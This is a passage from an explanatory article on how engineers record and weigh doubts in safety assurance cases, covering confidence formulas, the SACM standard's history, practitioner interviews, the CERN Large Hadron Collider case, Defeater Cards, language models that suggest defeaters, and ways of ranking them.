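Bloomfield and colleagues have a better defence of the numbers, based on a more modest use. The figures help them find the parts of a case that need more work, and judge how much confidence they would lose by using a cheaper argument for a less critical system. They do not use the final figure to accept or reject a case. In the farmland example, the motor claim accounts for half of the total doubt of 0.06, so testing the motors is probably the best use of the next month. That advice would be the same if all three doubts were twice as large, but it would be wrong if the engineers had misjudged which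 doubt was the largest.

Keeping the numbers out of the final decision is difficult, though. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula that connects confidence with failures:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(\text{failure if faulty})\times(1-\text{confidence that there is no fault})$$

They apply it to protection systems in nuclear plants, where early regulators seem to have assumed that a system was faulty and required enough testing to show that it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had accepted a confidence of 0.9 that the system had no dangerous fault, showing that it failed on fewer than 1 in 100 would have been enough. By the arithmetic used for the drone's test flights, this would take about 300 successful tests instead of 3,000. An overconfident assessor could therefore make an inadequate system look acceptable.

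Bloomfield and Rushby expect that their own calculation will often fall short of 0.9, so they expect people to judge whether confidence is high enough by considering the case as a whole. This avoids relying on doubtful arithmetic, but the 0.9 is then an expert's opinion, which has its own problems.

### Why SACM has no standard field for confidence

In May 2011, Samuel Redwine of MITRE asked OMG to add an uncertainty attribute to claims, mainly for compatibility with the international standard on assurance cases. According to OMG's *Uncertainty characteristic for claims* (2011), the suggested formats included a probability from 0 to 1, a standard deviation, error rates, and a scale of none, low, medium, large and unknown. That November, Adelard's Luke Emmet reported that the part of SACM that covers arguments had no way to handle confidence.

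The part of the standard that covered evidence already had a confidence setting, but OMG's *Lack of agreement the attribute types* (2011) records a complaint that the settings for evaluating evidence used inconsistent formats. Confidence, for example, was a whole number from 0 to 100. When OMG postponed Redwine's request in version 1.1, the people revising the standard still disagreed about whether the approach to evidence was fit for purpose. They thought that a probability might suit the most methods, but that users would need guidance on converting each method's results into one.

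OMG closed the request without adding the attribute in version 2.0. It explained that not even a small group in industry had accepted a common way to represent confidence and uncertainty. *No method of handling confidence in the ARM* (OMG, 2011) repeats this explanation for Emmet's request. OMG "deliberately pulled back from standardising in these areas" and also removed an existing scale for levels of support. Authors could instead use a tagged value or a claim about a claim.

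SACM 2.3, the formal version, still has no standard field for confidence and mentions it only as an example of what a metaClaim might be about. The optional part of the 2.4 drafts that covers advanced arguments would let authors express strength of belief in numbers, so the format may change before practice does. OMG's spring 2026 list of 35 open issues shows little sign of demand for this, as no title mentions confidence or uncertainty.

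Researchers have not settled on a common method. Assurance 2.0 produces one probability, Dempster-Shafer theory produces three quantities, subjective logic adds a base rate, and *Certus* produces a fuzzy set. If one tool passed the figure 0.94 to another, the person receiving it would need to know whether it meant the probability that the claim is true, or a belief of 0.94 with the other 0.06 uncommitted.

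## Do these ways of recording doubt help in practice?

Engineers who search for defeaters often report finding problems they had missed. But the published evidence is mostly interviews and case studies, and much of it comes from people who develop or sell the methods. It also covers eliminative argumentation far more than GSN's dialectic extension, Assurance 2.0 or SACM.

### Interviews with practitioners

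For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems for an average of 16 years. Fifteen had used GSN, six had used CAE and five had used eliminative argumentation, but no more than two had used SACM. The table shows some of the ways the interviewees judged whether to trust a case.

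| Method | Participants who mentioned using it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the argument separately | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Assurance 2.0 | 1 or 2 |

The questions were open, so some participants may have used methods that they did not mention.

One participant's team had already written safety cases for several releases of its product. When it began to record doubts, it found about 25 problems it had not noticed before, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. Another review of any kind might have revealed some of these, but the team had also had a chance to find them each time it wrote an earlier safety case.

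Participants preferred qualitative methods. Thirteen viewed calculating confidence negatively, and only two had tried it on a real system. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. Another participant did not want to explain to a regulator where a figure of 86 per cent came from.

The most common barriers to assessing confidence were these:

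- **Extra work** (13 participants). It can be hard to persuade a manager to delay a project.
- **Inadequate guidance** (12). Standards may require an assurance case without explaining how to judge confidence in it, and research papers can be hard to apply.
- **Results that are hard to interpret** (10). If a calculation gives 0.82, is that enough to put a system into use?
- **Subjectivity** (9). Two experts may reach different results from the same argument.
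- **Doubt about the method itself** (9). With defeaters, for example, nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

Seventeen participants said assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three also remembered projects where it had a negative effect. Fourteen used the results to communicate with decision-makers and other interested people, but only six used them to help decide whether to deploy a system.

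Diemert, Shortt and Weber recruited participants through their professional networks. Diemert has helped develop eliminative argumentation and works for Critical Systems Labs, which sells software for it. The share of engineers who use defeaters is therefore probably lower across industry than the 12 out of 19 in this sample.

### The case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider

The most detailed public example of eliminative argumentation concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. Its two beams could badly damage the machine if they strayed, so a machine protection system monitors them and must remove them within 400 microseconds of a failure.

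*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues) first described the assurance case for this system in 2023. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues) later examined what the case had achieved. Four engineers, three of them from Critical Systems Labs, built the case from public documents. It has 506 nodes, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters.

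One claim is that a request to remove the beams will reach the right equipment within 100 microseconds. One defeater is that damage to the signal loop might block the request. The answer is that the loop carries a continuous signal while everything is working. Damage would stop the signal, and the equipment treats the loss of signal as a request to remove the beams.

The engineers sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts reviewed the result.

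| Category | Defeaters before CERN's review | Defeaters after |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Some understanding | 24 | 14 |
| Not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Residual risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |

After the review, ten defeaters were still unexplored or residual. The CERN experts confirmed that all ten were relevant and that the public documents did not cover them in detail. Millet and colleagues had earlier made the stronger claim that ten defeaters exposed unmitigated risks in the protection system. However, CERN may have safeguards that no public document mentions, so a risk that the documents do not cover may still be mitigated in the machine. Neither report describes any change to the machine as a result.

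Viger and colleagues also calculated what share of the relevant doubts the engineers had found. The engineers had correctly marked 102 defeaters as relevant. They had wrongly dismissed two, and the CERN experts added one more and turned three claims into defeaters, which makes six misses. The share is therefore

$$\frac{102}{102+6}\approx 0.94$$

This figure is too high because a doubt counts as missed only if the three reviewers noticed it. A hazard that nobody had thought of, like ice in the drone example, would not lower it.

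Defeaters also showed where one part of the system depended on another. Each engineer wrote about a different subsystem. For example, the claim that certain absorbers could safely take in stray particles might not hold if the beam had an abnormal density, which the absorbers' subsystem does not control. The team recorded this doubt as a defeater and answered it with a link to the part of the argument about monitoring the beam. The finished case has six links between branches, all beneath defeaters.

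The work took 91.9 working days, which Viger and colleagues call negligible compared with the roughly $200 million cost of the protection system. That is fair for CERN, but the drone's manufacturer might hesitate to spend more than four months of an engineer's time on a safety case.

Other companies have used the method too. Viger and colleagues cite an earlier account of seven industrial cases of 14 to 513 nodes each, though its lessons were informal and the full cases are not public. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, writes that the method allows "a harsh, cold light to be shone into the corners of the argument". It reasons that engineers have to argue that their system is *unsafe*, so confirmation bias makes them look harder for faults.

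### Defeater Cards

A defeater in a diagram is usually a single sentence. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues propose a structured record for each one, organized by the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The table shows what a card for the drone's weather defeater might contain.

| Part of the card | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Type: evidence validity. Version: 1. Status: open |
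| What is in doubt? | The step from the test log to the battery claim. A reviewer noticed the problem when comparing the log with weather records |
| Why does it matter? | Assumption: this battery holds less usable charge in the cold. Severity: high, because the log is the only evidence |
| Who assessed it? | A battery engineer and a safety reviewer |
| When does it apply? | During flights below freezing |
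| Where does it apply? | The battery, in outdoor use |
| How will the manufacturer respond? | Forbid flights below freezing until it has done winter tests. Limitation: forecasts can be wrong. Residual risk: the temperature may drop during a flight |

A GSN diagram could show the objection, its target, the weather records and perhaps a cross. It has no set place for the severity of the doubt, the assumptions behind it, the assessors' expertise or the limits of the response. An author could add nodes for these, but Gohar and colleagues warn that the diagram would soon become unwieldy.

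In their own drone example, a system combines several sensors to detect other aircraft, and the safety argument assumes that this makes detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors instead.

The extra detail also helps a reader find fault with the response. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it would not fix the radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles that the card also lists as causes. Even when every field is filled in, the entries may not make sense. This card records delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit.

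A card may still not show who accepted a doubt. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording people's expertise but not their identity, to protect privacy. If a manager approved the drone despite the weather defeater, an auditor could read the reasons on the card but might have to look elsewhere for the manager's name.

The researchers evaluated the format by filling in cards themselves. Their paper presents one for the drone and one for a program made of DNA strands, and they published 12 more, drawn from seven systems. These examples show that the format can describe very different problems, but not that reviewers with cards find more faults or that the benefit is worth the time. The researchers leave user studies to future work. They suggest trying the cards first on projects where one team develops the system and another maintains it.

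### Language models that propose defeaters

Early tests of language models are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explored whether the model understood eliminative argumentation. *CoDefeater* (2024) compared GPT-3.5's suggestions with 103 defeaters from the CERN case and 20 from a case about a drone's battery. The model was given one claim at a time and no other information about the system. Its suggestions fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14 per cent.

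GPT-3.5 also generated five plausible doubts that the drone's analysts had not listed. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge attacking birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints, but the paper does not count these.

GPT-3.5 was poor at challenging unstated assumptions. For example, its output did not raise the possibility that CERN's protection system was monitoring the wrong signal. It might have missed the weather problem in the invented drone argument for the same reason. However, the model is long out of date, and current models might do much better.

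*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives more useful figures, based on a 2024 conference paper of the same title. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used a model to help develop assurance cases.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Generated defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | About 32% |
| Generated defeaters with concrete details of what was wrong, where and why | About 52% |
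| Generated defeaters that were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair | About 5% |
| Defeaters that only people found | About 23% |
| Defeaters that only the model found | About 30% |

If the last two figures are shares of all the defeaters found in the user study, people working alone would have missed about 30 per cent, and the model alone about 23 per cent. There is no separate figure for redundant suggestions, but practitioners adopted about a third of what the model proposed.

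Viger argues that using a language model to suggest defeaters is relatively safe, because an invented defeater only creates false doubt, whereas an invented fact in a safety argument can create false confidence. This is true of any single suggestion, but engineers still have to check each one, and a long list might persuade them that nothing is missing.

Later research has moved towards automating the checks. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to judge the quality of suggested defeaters automatically, because expert reviews are subjective. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review whole GSN cases. It notes that most earlier attempts to find defeaters with language models used eliminative argumentation, so they give little evidence of how well the approach would work with other notations. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts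 of useful, redundant and missed defeaters for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Which defeater should a team investigate first?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to rank unresolved defeaters:

1. Start with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument.
2. Next, take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved true.
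3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score is

$$\frac{w_P\times\text{probability}+w_I\times\text{impact}}{w_E\times\text{effort}}$$

where the probability is the chance that the defeater is true, the impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and the effort is the work needed to settle the matter. All three range from 0 to 1. The team chooses the weights $w_P$, $w_I$ and $w_E$.

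The example claim is that a developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. Neither defeater falls under the first two steps, so the outcome depends on the score, with all the weights set to 1. The inputs are hypothetical.

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cyberattacks of new types have gone undetected for many weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
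| Managers under pressure to keep a system online have ignored shutdown procedures | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore begin with the undetected attacks. The order would be the same without the impacts. The paper acknowledges that the probabilities are about ten times as large as the impacts, and advises teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

Adding probability and impact can rank a trivial problem above a more serious one. Suppose that the drone's manufacturer has two open defeaters, each with an effort of 0.5. The first, that the test log omits a serial number, is 90 per cent likely but would have an impact of only 0.01. The second, that the battery gauges read too high, is 20 per cent likely and would have an impact of 0.5. With equal weights, the serial number scores 1.82 and the gauges score 1.4, so the manufacturer would deal with the serial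 number first. Multiplying probability by impact would reverse the order, as would a much larger weight for impact.

The ranking can also depend on how the author drew the argument. The drone's weather defeater would rank first if it attacked the reasoning, but it could rank lower if it attacked a side-claim.

The formula also treats defeaters as independent, although one test might settle several of them. A rough ranking could still help a team with dozens of open doubts, provided someone checks whether the order makes sense.

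### The costs of recording doubt

Recording doubts makes a diagram larger, and the answer to each doubt may need its own claims and evidence. The CERN team used software that could hide branches and search for nodes. Defeater Cards keep some of the detail out of the diagram, but a reader then has to consult two documents.

Some of the people Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed also worried about leaving resolved defeaters in the finished case. A regulator unfamiliar with the method might see a long list of doubts and conclude that the system was unsafe.

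A team can also add weak defeaters to make its case look stronger. The interviewees noted that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then "resolve" it. The drone's claim had an $i|n$ score of $1|4$, meaning one of its four doubts had been eliminated. Adding and resolving ten trivial doubts would raise the score to $11|14$ without making the drone any safer.

Gohar and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out or misclassifying serious doubts. They admit that their cards do not prevent it, and suggest using outside assessors, formal criteria for completeness and automatic searches of failure records. Each card does at least include a reason and a severity that a reader can question.

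There is no agreed point at which to stop looking for defeaters. Failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how parts of a system could fail, does have criteria for deciding when the work is finished. Millet and colleagues tracked how quickly their team added defeaters, to judge when it understood the system well enough to ask CERN's experts probing questions. A team could also treat a falling rate as a sign that it was nearly done, but the rate would also fall if the team had run out of ideas.

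### Has anyone compared the notations?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of GSN, eliminative argumentation, CAE or Assurance 2.0, and SACM as ways of recording doubt. Viger and colleagues did not compare their CERN case with any alternative, and they cite other researchers' complaint that assurance case methods lack systematic evaluation. In *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees considers eliminative argumentation alongside other leading ways of assessing hazards and risks in the same CERN system. That discussion could help an engineer choose a method of analysis, but not a notation for defeaters.

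Diemert, Shortt and Weber call for controlled experiments on methods of assessing confidence. Researchers could test notations the same way, by planting known faults in a public safety case such as CERN's and assigning engineers at random to different notations. They could then count each group's correct finds, false alarms and hours spent. One group should search without a special notation, because some of the benefit may come simply from setting aside time to look for faults.
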